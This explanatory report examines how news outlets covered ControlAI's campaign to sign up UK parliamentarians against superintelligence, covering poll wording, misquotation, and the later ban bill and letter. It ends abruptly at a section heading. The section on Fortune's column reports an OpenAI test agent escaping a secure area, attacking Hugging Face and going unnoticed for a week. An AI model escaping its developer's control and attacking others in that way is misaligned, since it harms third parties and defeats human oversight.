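# Media coverage of ControlAI's campaign to sign up UK parliamentarians

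## The campaign and the statement that parliamentarians signed

ControlAI is a non-profit organisation that campaigns against the development of superintelligence (also called artificial superintelligence, or ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans across most or all tasks. Since late 2024 its staff have asked UK lawmakers to sign a three-paragraph statement on the subject. By 5 May 2026 ControlAI counted 125 supporters, and the Guardian, Fortune and other outlets have reported on the growing list.

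Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI and is its chief executive. According to ControlAI's *About Us*, the organisation is a private company limited by guarantee in Britain, a common legal form for non-profits, and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, a tax status that allows non-profits to lobby. Miotti put the team at fewer than 15 people in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026). Donations were its main source of income between February and December 2025, according to its entry in the German Bundestag's lobby register.

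ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, an opinion article for TIME, Miotti (2026) wrote, "Governments need to act now to prohibit superintelligence." The impact report describes a longer plan, which is to first make lawmakers and the public aware of the risk, then pass national laws against developing superintelligence, and then negotiate international agreements modelled on those that limit nuclear weapons. ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, defines the term by power rather than by skill at tasks, as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation".

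The text that British lawmakers signed is a good deal milder than this.

### The text, sentence by sentence

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* opens by saying that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of big AI companies have declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". This refers to a one-sentence declaration that the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. ControlAI's paraphrase is fair, though it leaves out the original's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Hassabis won their Nobel Prizes in 2024,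 the year after they signed.

Strictly speaking, a lawmaker who supports this sentence affirms only that the experts said what they said, which is true. ControlAI takes support to mean more. Leticia García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, wrote that supporters "acknowledged the concern that AI poses an extinction risk to humanity". She is the organisation's senior policy advisor for the UK and gave the briefings herself. Her reading seems reasonable as long as it keeps the word "concern". Staff in Parliament had warned ControlAI that nobody would sign a text with "extinction" in it, so the signatories presumably knew what they were associating themselves with. But a report that they expect AI to kill everyone would go beyond the statement.

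The second paragraph has two sentences, both in the supporter's own voice. In the first, the supporter says that specialised AI, such as systems for science and medicine, is good for growth, innovation and public services. The second reads, "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security", with "would" rather than "could". The statement doesn't define either kind of AI. Some specialised programs already outperform people at their one task, so a hurried reader could miss that ControlAI is distinguishing the two kinds by breadth and power. This paragraph is also the source of the national security frame in some of the coverage. Fortune (2026), for example, described the whole campaign as an effort to get the government to recognise superintelligence as a security threat.

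The statement's only demand is in its last sentence, which says Britain can have the benefits of AI and reduce the risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation". Binding regulation means legal duties on AI developers, rather than voluntary commitments that companies can drop. The Labour Party made the promise in its manifesto for the 2024 election, which included binding rules for the "handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. After winning, Labour repeated the intention in the King's Speech, the list of planned laws that the monarch reads out when a session of Parliament opens. Neither the speech nor the government's briefing notes indicated what the rules would contain.

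More than two years later, that promise is still largely unfulfilled. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it wide powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. But ministers want an international agreement before a dedicated AI law, as *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported in December.

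### What a supporter does not commit to

The statement's three paragraphs do not call for a ban or name a bill, a deadline or a regulator, and signing it does not commit a parliamentarian to vote in a particular way. On the same page, ControlAI also invites MPs to take up a draft bill that it prepared with parliamentary lawyers, but signatories are not obliged to do so. In an endorsement on ControlAI's page about its UK work, the actor Stephen Fry urges MPs to introduce the draft as a private member's bill, which is a bill from a parliamentarian who is not a minister. Such bills rarely become law without government support.

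The statement calls for regulation. One could argue that its second paragraph already implies a prohibition, because if superintelligence would compromise security no matter who builds it, letting a company build it under licence makes little sense. But a supporter can consistently believe that strict rules would make such systems safe, or would stop only the dangerous ones. ControlAI's staff treat the ban as a later step. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez explained that the statement was meant to raise awareness and gather a coalition, and that conversations turned to prohibition as parliamentarians learned more about the issue.

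Unlike the British statement, the German version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* includes an international regime to prohibit superintelligent AI. The German page looks like a draft, since it names Canada, apparently by mistake, as the country that should negotiate this regime. In Britain, support for a ban needs evidence other than signatures on the statement. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that a September 2026 letter asking the prime minister to back a bill for a ban, from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, had the names of more than 70 MPs and peers. ControlAI's home page makes it easy to confuse support for the statement with support for a ban. Its headline message is about prohibition, the "over 125 UK lawmakers" who support the campaign appear further down, and the text they signed is on a linked page.

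### From cold email to parliamentary action

Most public information about ControlAI's method comes from García Martínez and from an assessment of the campaign by lgonza and a co-author, both members of the group Torchbearer Community. Neither source is independent. Torchbearer Community collaborates with ControlAI, some ControlAI staff founded it and belong to it, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on the draft. lgonza and the co-author disclose all of this in their opening lines and invite criticism. Their data on ControlAI come from its own report, its website and conversations with its staff, so the assessment cannot be used to check ControlAI's numbers.

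The assessment has five steps. The first is cold outreach, which means writing to parliamentarians the organisation has no connection with. García Martínez began by picking out those with a known interest in AI, found this slow, and did better by contacting everyone and following up "relentlessly".

A briefing of about 45 minutes follows, usually with two people from ControlAI. She advises against opening with the claim that AI could cause extinction, since a policy advisor has little authority to make it. Instead she hands over the 2023 declaration and lets the parliamentarian read the list of names. Some object that technology bosses exaggerate the danger to attract investment. She answers that scientists with no such interest have given the same warning, and that some employees were ready to forfeit millions of dollars in equity to do so. She also brings recent press articles on AI risk,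 which parliamentarians often ask to keep. The campaign therefore uses news coverage as well as generating some of it.

ControlAI then asks the parliamentarian to sign the statement, and later encourages supporters to say something publicly in their own words. The last step is parliamentary action. Supporters spoke in two House of Lords debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March, Sobel and a cross-party group of MPs proposed amending a bill to let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Sobel drafted the amendment with ControlAI's input. It has no legal force unless Parliament adopts it.

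lgonza and the co-author report that 48.5% of the lawmakers ControlAI briefs go on to sign, up from the one in three that García Martínez reported in May 2025. The rate covers only people who met ControlAI and did not already support the cause, so it excludes anyone who signed by email without a meeting or agreed in person before the meeting began. These exclusions make sense for measuring how persuasive a briefing is, but they leave out many people. The assessment counts a little over 160 meetings. At 48.5%, those would have produced about 78 supporters, so I estimate that a little over a third of the 125 signed by some other route.

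The figure leaves out lawmakers who never answered the first email. Someone who gives a stranger 45 minutes to talk about AI risk is probably more receptive than someone who deletes the message, so the figure doesn't measure opinion in Parliament or show that half of all MPs would sign if ControlAI could reach them.

### When the campaign began, and how fast it grew

ControlAI's accounts differ on when the campaign began. García Martínez writes that the organisation briefed parliamentarians and asked for their support from September 2024, and did so "systematically" from November. The page on ControlAI's UK work also gives November. The impact report covers results from December 2024, and the Torchbearer account starts in that month too. These dates may be consistent, since a pilot, a systematic effort and a reporting period can begin at different times, but the choice of starting date affects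 any claim about the campaign's speed.

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and put it at or near the top for pace: about 94 parliamentarians a year, with roughly three staff on the work. The People's Pledge, which campaigned from 2011 for a referendum on EU membership, gained 87 MPs in about twelve months, and Zero Hour, a small group that promotes a climate and nature bill, has averaged about 45 parliamentarians a year. The authors add that signatures are not policy. The only two campaigns that they found to match ControlAI's pace also had larger results: the People's Pledge contributed to the Brexit referendum, and the Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth launched in 2005, led to the Climate Change Act of 2008. ControlAI had nothing comparable to show by May 2026.

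The figure of 94 a year assumes sixteen months. Counting from September 2024 gives twenty months and lowers the rate to 75. The comparison with the People's Pledge is also uneven, because the Pledge's 87 were all MPs. ControlAI had 46 or 47 MPs by May 2026, or about 35 a year even over sixteen months. The paper rates the request as demanding, which is fair for most signatories given the word "extinction". It is arguably less demanding for Labour MPs, because the statement only calls for a Labour government to keep its party's promise.

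### Who the 125 are

In this campaign, "parliamentarian" means a member of any of five bodies. Two are the chambers of the UK Parliament at Westminster. The House of Commons has 650 elected MPs, and the House of Lords is unelected and can revise and delay most laws but seldom stops them. The other three are the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which make law on matters such as health and education and have no vote on bills at Westminster.

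Of the 125 supporters on 5 May 2026, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. An undated copy of ControlAI's list has 120 different names (one MP, Kim Johnson, appears twice), which divide as follows.

| Legislature | Title of members | Supporters on the list |
|---|---|---|
| House of Commons | MP | 44 |
| House of Lords | peer or bishop | 44 |
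| Scottish Parliament | MSP | 16 |
| Senedd (Welsh Parliament) | MS | 9 |
| Northern Ireland Assembly | MLA | 7 |

Some of the 25 supporters from the Scottish and Welsh parliaments may no longer hold a seat, because both parliaments held elections on 7 May 2026, two days after the count of 125.

ControlAI calls the group cross-party, and it is, but most of its MPs are Labour. Going by the party for which they won their seats, 25 of the 44 MPs are Labour, five are from the Scottish National Party, three are Conservatives, one is a Liberal Democrat and two are from parties in Northern Ireland. The other eight are all the MPs that the Greens and the Welsh party Plaid Cymru elected in 2024, four from each. Some of the best-known signatories are in the Lords, including Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary.

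"100 parliamentarians" is therefore a very different claim from "100 MPs". When ControlAI passed 100 supporters in December 2025, fewer than half of them can have been MPs, and when it reached 125, still only about 7% of the Commons had signed. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls*, which retold the Guardian's report of the 100-supporter milestone, correctly used "parliamentarians".

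## How news outlets reported the growing number of supporters

ControlAI's list had 16 names when TIME reported on it in February 2025, more than 100 when the Guardian did in December 2025, and more than 125 when Fortune did in July 2026. Only the Guardian seems to have treated the number itself as the news. TIME was reporting on a poll, and Fortune was reporting on an AI agent that had broken out of a test.

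### TIME leads with a poll

ControlAI commissioned a YouGov survey and gave TIME the results first. Perrigo (2025), in *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*, published them on 6 February, as political leaders and technology bosses prepared for an AI summit in Paris. He reported that 87% of Britons would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and that 60% favoured outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI. Only 9% trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest when discussing regulation. Perrigo contrasted the public's views with the record of a Labour government that had promised AI rules and then "dragged its feet". TIME gave the article a blunter headline for search engines and social media: "Exclusive: Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI".

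About halfway through the article, Perrigo gives the number of lawmakers supporting the campaign and says they belong to both main parties, but he doesn't name or quote any of them. Miotti is the only person he quotes on the poll's findings. Miotti accuses the government of sidelining its promises "for the shiny attraction of growth" and asks for "narrow, targeted, surgical AI regulation", which is milder than some of the measures his own poll asked about. The article includes no reply from a government spokesperson and no critic of the campaign. The closest it comes to an opposing view is a sentence on the technology industry's complaint that EU rules have held it back, which leads into Miotti's case for narrower regulation.

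Perrigo quoted the campaign statement from its second paragraph onwards. He left out the opening sentence, which contains the word "extinction", perhaps just to save space. TIME's readers therefore learned that 16 lawmakers considered superintelligence a threat to national and global security, but not that they had signed a text about human extinction. Their signing was arguably the more surprising fact, since parliamentary staff had told ControlAI that nobody would sign such a text. Perrigo also wrote that the lawmakers wanted laws specifically for "superintelligent" systems, but they had signed a call to regulate "the most powerful AI systems", which could cover products already on sale.

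### What a commissioned poll can and cannot show

YouGov questioned 2,344 adults online on 16 and 17 January 2025 and weighted the answers to match the UK adult population. The sampling error on the 60% figure would be about two percentage points either way for a random sample of that size. Online samples are not quite random, but most British adults would still very likely have answered the question the same way that week.

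The harder problem is that neither Perrigo's article nor ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) gives the wording of the question. *A Journalist's Guide to Understanding Polls & Surveys*, from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, advises reporters to get the exact wording and check that a question offering an argument for one answer also offers one for the other. It is hard to disagree that companies should prove a product safe before selling it. The 87% might be much lower if the question also mentioned a drawback, such as later access to new medicines.

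ControlAI's own figures suggest how much can depend on phrasing. By its summary, 73% of respondents favoured "halting the quick development of superintelligence", but 60% supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans. Survey respondents may see these as nearly the same policy. "Smarter-than-human" is also vague, because a chess program already fits it in one narrow sense. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of survey research published two weeks before TIME's article, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that results in this field depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. They cite a survey from the UK's Office for National Statistics in which 43% of British adults thought AI's risks and benefits were equal, 28% thought the risks were greater, and 14% thought the benefits were greater. Without the 43%, the results would appear to show only that pessimists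 outnumber optimists two to one.

The Market Research Society's checklist for evaluating polls, MRS (2024), begins with who commissioned the poll and whether that client has an interest in the outcome. ControlAI, which commissioned the YouGov poll, plainly did. TIME told its readers who the client was, which was its main obligation to them. ControlAI's interest doesn't make YouGov's fieldwork wrong, but a client helps decide which questions to ask and which answers to promote. For the same reason, the British Polling Council's *Opinion Polls*, a guidance page for journalists, cautions against simply trusting the press release that comes with a poll.

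Other evidence supports the general direction of the results. Dreksler and colleagues found that the public broadly supports AI regulation and has low to middling trust in technology companies to govern themselves. In a debate on 10 December 2025, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds, who supports ControlAI's campaign, cited a survey by two research bodies, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute (record republished by Parallel Parliament, 2025). It found that 72% of the public would feel more comfortable with AI if it were properly regulated. TIME's main headline, about stricter rules, is therefore well supported, but there is much less evidence for the alternative headline, about a ban.

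Even a perfectly worded poll would not show how strongly people care. Dreksler and colleagues point out that people's stated attitudes poorly predict whether they will act on them politically. An MP reading TIME could conclude that constituents would approve of a strict AI law, but not that any of them would change their vote over it. ControlAI's summary overstates the results by calling them a "public mandate".

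### Sixty lawmakers who signed something else

In August 2025 TIME published another exclusive about UK lawmakers and AI safety, reporting that 60 of them had signed an open letter organised by PauseAI, a separate activist group. The 60 are therefore not part of the rise in ControlAI's supporters from 16 to 100.

PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now has 63 signatories, was addressed to the head of Google DeepMind rather than to the government. It accused the company of breaking promises made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, because Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without a safety report. The signatories wanted Google to define when a model counts as deployed, set a timetable for safety reports and name its outside testers, but they did not ask for a new law. PauseAI's method also differed from ControlAI's, since its volunteers wrote to their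 own MPs. Nolan (2025) covered the letter for Fortune in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* and got a reply from the company, which stood by its testing and said that the UK's AI Security Institute had examined the model.

The confusion is understandable, because some of the same people signed both texts. Lord Browne, Baroness Kidron, the bishop of Oxford and the MP Ben Lake all appear on PauseAI's letter and back ControlAI's campaign, so adding the two totals would count them twice. Both organisations were also mentioned when MPs debated AI safety on 10 December 2025. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened the debate, thanked two people from PauseAI for helping him prepare. The next MP to speak, Labour's Sarah Russell, said she could see people from ControlAI in the public gallery.

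### The Guardian's report and its retellings

On 8 December, two days before that debate, the Guardian reported that more than 100 parliamentarians had joined ControlAI's campaign. At least four other outlets wrote their own versions of the story: TechRepublic, the London business newspaper City AM (*MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*), the Christian charity CARE (*Parliamentarians call for AI regulation*), and the digital policy news service Digital Watch (*UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*). Only TechRepublic credits the Guardian, but the other three overlap so heavily with the Guardian's article that all four are probably based on it, although a press release from ControlAI could explain some of the resemblance.

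CARE has the fullest quotations. Lord Browne, the Labour peer and former defence secretary, compared superintelligence with nuclear war. Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative peer and former environment minister, said governments were "miles behind the AI companies" and wanted Britain to champion an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence until people know how to contain it. Steven Croft, the bishop of Oxford, had wider worries, including mental health and the environment, and asked for minimum testing standards and a watchdog for AI in the public sector. Miotti thought mandatory standards would be necessary within a year or two, and accused AI companies of lobbying to stall regulation while some of them warned that AI could destroy humanity. City AM adds Jonathan Berry, the former AI minister listed by ControlAI as Viscount Camrose, who wanted binding global rules with "tripwires"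 for very powerful models, plus off switches.

News outlets mostly framed the campaign as a matter of Britain's independence from the United States. City AM, TechRepublic and Digital Watch all describe it as urging the prime minister, Keir Starmer, to resist or distance himself from American opposition to strict AI rules, and TechRepublic calls AI the "truest test" of whether Britain will diverge from US policy. The campaign statement mentions neither the United States nor lobbying, so a supporter could believe that the government was stalling for its own reasons.

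The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology replied for the government that "AI is already regulated in the UK". That is true in a limited sense. According to a House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026, general laws and non-binding principles apply to AI wherever people use it, but Britain has no AI-specific legislation. The department's answer therefore doesn't meet the supporters' request for binding regulation. CARE and TechRepublic both noted that Labour's promised law had not appeared.

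None of the four outlets quoted anyone who doubts that superintelligence is dangerous. The people they included from AI companies also expressed alarm. CARE quoted Tom Lue of Google DeepMind on the harm a "race to the bottom" would do, and City AM cited Jared Kaplan of Anthropic on a choice humanity may face by 2030 about whether to let AI systems train themselves.

The story changed a little each time someone retold it. City AM's headline has "MPs" where its first sentence has "parliamentarians", and Digital Watch makes the same slip in its summary line. In City AM's case the three supporters named in the article, Browne, Goldsmith and Berry, were all members of the House of Lords. Browne's comparison came out in three forms:

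| Outlet | Wording | Whose view |
|---|---|---|
| CARE | "most perilous technological development since we gained the ability to wage nuclear war" | Browne's |
| City AM | "most perilous technological development since nuclear weapons" | The whole cross-party group's |
| TechRepublic | "the most perilous technological development" that humanity has ever created | Browne's |

CARE's version is probably closest to what the peer said, since it is the most specific. TechRepublic's is stronger, because it ranks superintelligence above nuclear weapons instead of calling it the worst thing since them. City AM softened "would be" to "could become" but attributed the peer's analogy to the whole campaign, so 100 people appear to share it.

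Digital Watch similarly attributed the testing standards and the public-sector watchdog to "campaigners", while CARE attributes them to the bishop. It also changed Goldsmith's proposed agreement to prohibit superintelligence into agreements "limiting" it. Neither the watchdog nor the international agreement is in the statement. City AM ran two of Miotti's remarks together, so that "It's quite urgent" follows his complaint about lobbying. In CARE's account, he was talking about how soon mandatory standards would be necessary. These errors are small, and most readers would still get roughly the right idea, but anyone using these articles as evidence of what more than 100 parliamentarians believe would get several things wrong.

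TechRepublic's most misleading word is "investigation", which it used for the Guardian's article. The word suggests that reporters uncovered the number, when a campaign group was counting its own supporters and wanted people to know. *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation* (Hersey, 2025), an article for the regulatory news service MLex, more carefully attributed the news to "the coordinating group". Its headline also included the regulation's purpose of preventing "extinction risk", the part of the statement that TIME had omitted. The count soon reached Parliament's own research service, and the Lords Library briefing describes ControlAI as "supported by over 100 parliamentarians", citing ControlAI's website. The next sentence describes the organisation's call for a ban on superintelligence, so a peer preparing for the debate could easily have assumed that the 100 supported a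 ban too.

### The Epoch Times goes to ControlAI directly

The Epoch Times, an American newspaper, ran its report on 12 December. Friedman (2025), in *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*, drew on a ControlAI blog post from the previous day and on answers Miotti had emailed to the paper. The article gave Miotti more space than any of the other December retellings, and he used it to make further demands. He argued that countries should prohibit superintelligence, then negotiate an agreement to halt its development everywhere and restrict the technologies that lead to it. He also accused AI companies of lobbying to slow public awareness of "the extinction risk posed by superintelligence". The article does not mention American pressure on Britain, which was prominent in the versions that followed the Guardian.

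Friedman looked for opposing views. The government sent her the same lines about existing rules, and she quoted the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who believes that slowing AI down "will cost lives". Hers is the only one of these reports to quote a real dissenter, but the quotation came from a 2023 manifesto and was not about ControlAI or British lawmakers. Nobody in the article argues that the supporters are wrong about what Britain should do.

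The paper later corrected the article, which had originally reported that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed ControlAI's campaign. The campaign page mentions them as signatories of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 declaration. The mistake shows a weakness in how ControlAI presents its case, since the statement opens by appealing to the authority of famous scientists, and a hurried reader can take them for supporters of the campaign. Friedman's article, like TIME's, quotes the statement without that opening sentence, so her readers could not have spotted the problem themselves.

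### Fortune tells the story through one peer

*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), a Fortune column published on 30 July 2026, answers in the rest of its headline that politicians in London "increasingly think so". Ahmed's evidence is that more than 125 lawmakers back the campaign, but the list had already reached 125 by early May. "Increasingly" is fair over the eight months since the Guardian's report, though the total seems to have barely moved in the last three.

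The new development was that an autonomous agent OpenAI was testing had escaped from a secure area and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent was reportedly loose for a week before OpenAI realised. Ahmed's main interviewee, the Labour peer Baroness Berger, told him she "could not believe" how far she had to scroll through her news to find reports of it. The incident gave the column a recent example of an AI system getting out of its developer's control, which earlier coverage had lacked, though the agent was still a long way from superintelligence. Ahmed somewhat obscures this difference by starting with artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as people, and then calling it "superintelligence" in the next paragraph.

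Ahmed also reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has endorsed the campaign and wants an AI equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration, the agency that approves medicines. Hassabis calls for "robust safeguards" and a new regulatory regime led by America. The column includes nobody who thinks the danger is exaggerated and no reply from a minister or official, which is less of a fault in a column than it would be in a news report. Berger does, however, praise the new prime minister for giving AI a minister who attends cabinet.

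He writes that Berger is "leading the charge", and City AM had similarly described Browne and Goldsmith as leading the campaign. ControlAI's staff run it, and these peers are prominent supporters. Reporters probably prefer them because a former minister or a well-known politician makes a better story than an unfamiliar backbencher. As a result, the coverage rarely mentions elected supporters. TIME named no signatories, and City AM, TechRepublic, CARE, Friedman and Ahmed named only members of the House of Lords as supporters, apart from Harari, who is not a parliamentarian.

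Berger's priorities only partly match the statement she supports. Her first concern is that Britain is "completely reliant on American and Chinese AI models", and she would count "serious and significant investment" in British AI as part of success, along with formal recognition of the threat and guardrails. The statement covers neither foreign dependence nor public investment. It calls for binding regulation, which Ahmed leaves out of his description of the campaign, though Berger tells him there is a "definite need for regulation". Investment and regulation are compatible if she wants Britain to build specialised systems of the kind the statement praises, but much harder to reconcile if she wants it to compete with the leading American and Chinese companies. Ahmed does not ask her which she means.

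## How coverage changed when the demand became a ban

Fortune's July 2026 column was still about lawmakers who had signed a statement. By then one of them, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, had tried to change the law, and in September he asked the Commons to make superintelligence illegal. Reporters now had a bill to explain and an elected politician to quote, which most earlier stories had lacked.

### From a kill switch to a bill

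Sobel's first attempt, in March, was a "kill switch" amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, on emergency shutdowns of data centres. More than ten MPs supported it. In *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, ControlAI quotes him telling The Telegraph that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts". He also mentioned cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, a more familiar worry. A nuclear strike is a much smaller disaster than human extinction, and probably easier to raise with a minister responsible for security.

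An emergency switch leaves companies free to build superintelligence, and it only helps if the system runs in a British data centre and people can still turn it off. Sobel accepted that such a switch had limits when he announced his bill for a ban in July, in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*. He had already backed an international prohibition in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* in December 2025, before newspapers covered the idea.

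ControlAI wrote the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with help from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Sobel introduced it on 8 September. It would ban anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the UK, and would create criminal offences punishable by large fines or prison. It would also provide for monitoring and restricting the "precursors" to superintelligence, and require the government to seek an international agreement on a global ban.

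A court would need a definition of superintelligence before it could jail anyone for building it. The Pinsent Masons news article *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the bill's definition, a system that can seriously damage UK security through its "capability to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Because the test is capability, a company could not escape the ban by promising that its AI would be safe. But it is hard to know what a system can do before it exists, which is presumably why the bill also covers precursors.

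Most private members' bills lack government support and get little time in Parliament. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, one of the weaker ways to introduce a bill, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. Stan, writing for the technology site The Next Web, gave 13 November as the date of the second reading, normally the first full debate on a bill. For a Ten Minute Rule bill, such a date only means that the bill is in the queue for debate that Friday. If time runs out before the debate, a single MP can block the bill by calling out "object".

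### Long odds in the trade press, a movement in TIME

MLex reported the story a day early. Its article, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), put ControlAI's role in the headline and warned that such bills usually have little chance of passing but can raise awareness of an issue. Pinsent Masons also told its readers that ControlAI had drawn up the bill, which was very unlikely to pass. Both write for businesses that want to know whether a law will bind them, so the bill's chances of passing matter more to these readers than the argument for it.

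Outside groups often draft private members' bills, and there is nothing improper about it. The drafting matters here because ControlAI also counts the campaign's supporters and supplies many of the quotations. A reader who knows only that "lawmakers seek a ban" might think MPs came up with the idea and the wording themselves.

Pinsent Masons quoted Sobel's speech at length. He told MPs that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and that Britain needed to "take back control", the slogan of the 2016 campaign to leave the EU. In December 2025, reporters had framed the campaign around Britain's independence from American pressure. Sobel also appealed to sovereignty, but presented AI as the foreign power. The article then covers legal liability and a government toolkit for managing AI risk. The only commentator it quotes is one of the firm's lawyers, who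 discusses who is responsible when AI causes harm and offers no view on the ban.

On 7 September, speakers at an event in Parliament were still asking for regulation. They called for licences for advanced AI and a legal basis for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models, MLex reported (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*). Licensing is a different policy from the ban Sobel proposed the next day.

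TIME presented the British ban as part of a wider push. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, paired Sobel's bill with an American one from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, under a summary about "fears" of powerful systems escaping human control. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, the American bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. ControlAI's summary of the British bill includes no such pause.

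"Growing" fairly describes two proposals in one week, but the summary's "Bills in the U.S. and U.K." was slightly premature. Sanders and Casar had only announced their bill on 3 September. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reported that they unveiled it on 23 September. The same day, TIME ran Miotti's opinion article calling for prohibition. Pinsent Masons, which cited TIME's reporting on Sanders, added that his bill was unlikely to get far either, since Republicans controlled Congress and the Trump administration favoured AI development.

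### The 10% warning

On the day Sobel introduced his bill, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the companies racing to build superintelligence were "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger replied on X the next day that AI could kill all humans. He wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (making it reliably pursue the goals people intend).

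Hubinger's estimate included a number, a time frame and the word "personally", but headlines kept different parts of it. The Axios headline, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), omitted all three. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* included the number but not the decade. The San Francisco site SFist gave both in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026), though it rounded "more than 10%" down to 10%. The article's summary also included Hubinger's view that current risks are low, which readers need to understand that he was talking about future systems. The figure is one expert's judgement, and none of these reports cites an experiment or calculation to support it.

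Not all coverage of the warning mentioned the bill. The Press Association's report of 9 September, which the investment platform AJ Bell republished as *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, covers Hubinger, Coxon and an exchange about AI at Prime Minister's Questions. It does not mention Sobel, ControlAI or the ban, although the bill was one day old. In that exchange, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked about a Financial Times report that Anthropic was withholding its latest model from Britain's testers. Andy Burnham, who had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister by July, agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also provide solutions.

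### The letter to Burnham

Two days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to support Sobel's bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement. They wanted "a coalition of the willing" to deal with what they called a national and international security threat. According to Stan, Robert Booth of the Guardian reported the letter first, on 11 September. The letter has the same date, so somebody probably gave him an early copy.

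ControlAI published the letter. It probably also gathered the signatures, since it had written the bill and spent two years getting to know parliamentarians, but publishing the letter does not prove that it did.

According to Stan, the Guardian counted 15 former ministers among the signatories, along with Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Stan also names Labour's John McDonnell, Lord Goldsmith, the former Northern Ireland first minister Arlene Foster and the broadcaster Floella Benjamin. Most of these are again members of the Lords, but it was Sobel who spoke to the Guardian, saying he wanted "a clear framework where superintelligent AI cannot be created".

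IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) was the most dramatic version, with a headline that continues "After Anthropic Insider Warns of Human Extinction". "Kill switch" is wrong, or at least six months out of date, because it describes the March amendment, while the letter was about a ban. Elsewhere the page calls the demand "restrictions" and "international safeguards", which aren't quite right either, so a reader could come away with three different ideas of what the 70 wanted.

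The letter did come after Hubinger's estimate, as the headline has it. But the line below the headline also puts the "campaign" after the estimate, even though Sobel had announced the bill in July. Hubinger's post was not the reason for the bill, but it gave editors a reason to run the story that week and a number to include.

### Why 70 and 125 do not belong on the same graph

Fortune's figures of "more than 125" in July and "more than 70" in September count different groups backing different demands, so the lower number does not by itself show that ControlAI was losing support. The 125 had signed a call for binding regulation, and the 70 wanted a prohibition. Sobel made this distinction in his July article, describing the larger group as supporters of regulation and presenting the ban as his own bill.

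The 125 supporters include members of the devolved legislatures, while Stan describes the letter's signatories as MPs and peers, so the letter is better compared with the 93 supporters at Westminster. If every signatory had come from that group, roughly three-quarters of the group would have moved from supporting regulation to supporting a ban in four months.

The true share may well be lower, because some people could have signed the letter without supporting the statement. The two groups certainly overlap, since Foster appears on ControlAI's list of supporters and Goldsmith spoke for the campaign in December. We can't infer much from a missing name, because a supporter might oppose a ban, prefer a treaty, or not have answered the email.

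### "Not the right approach"

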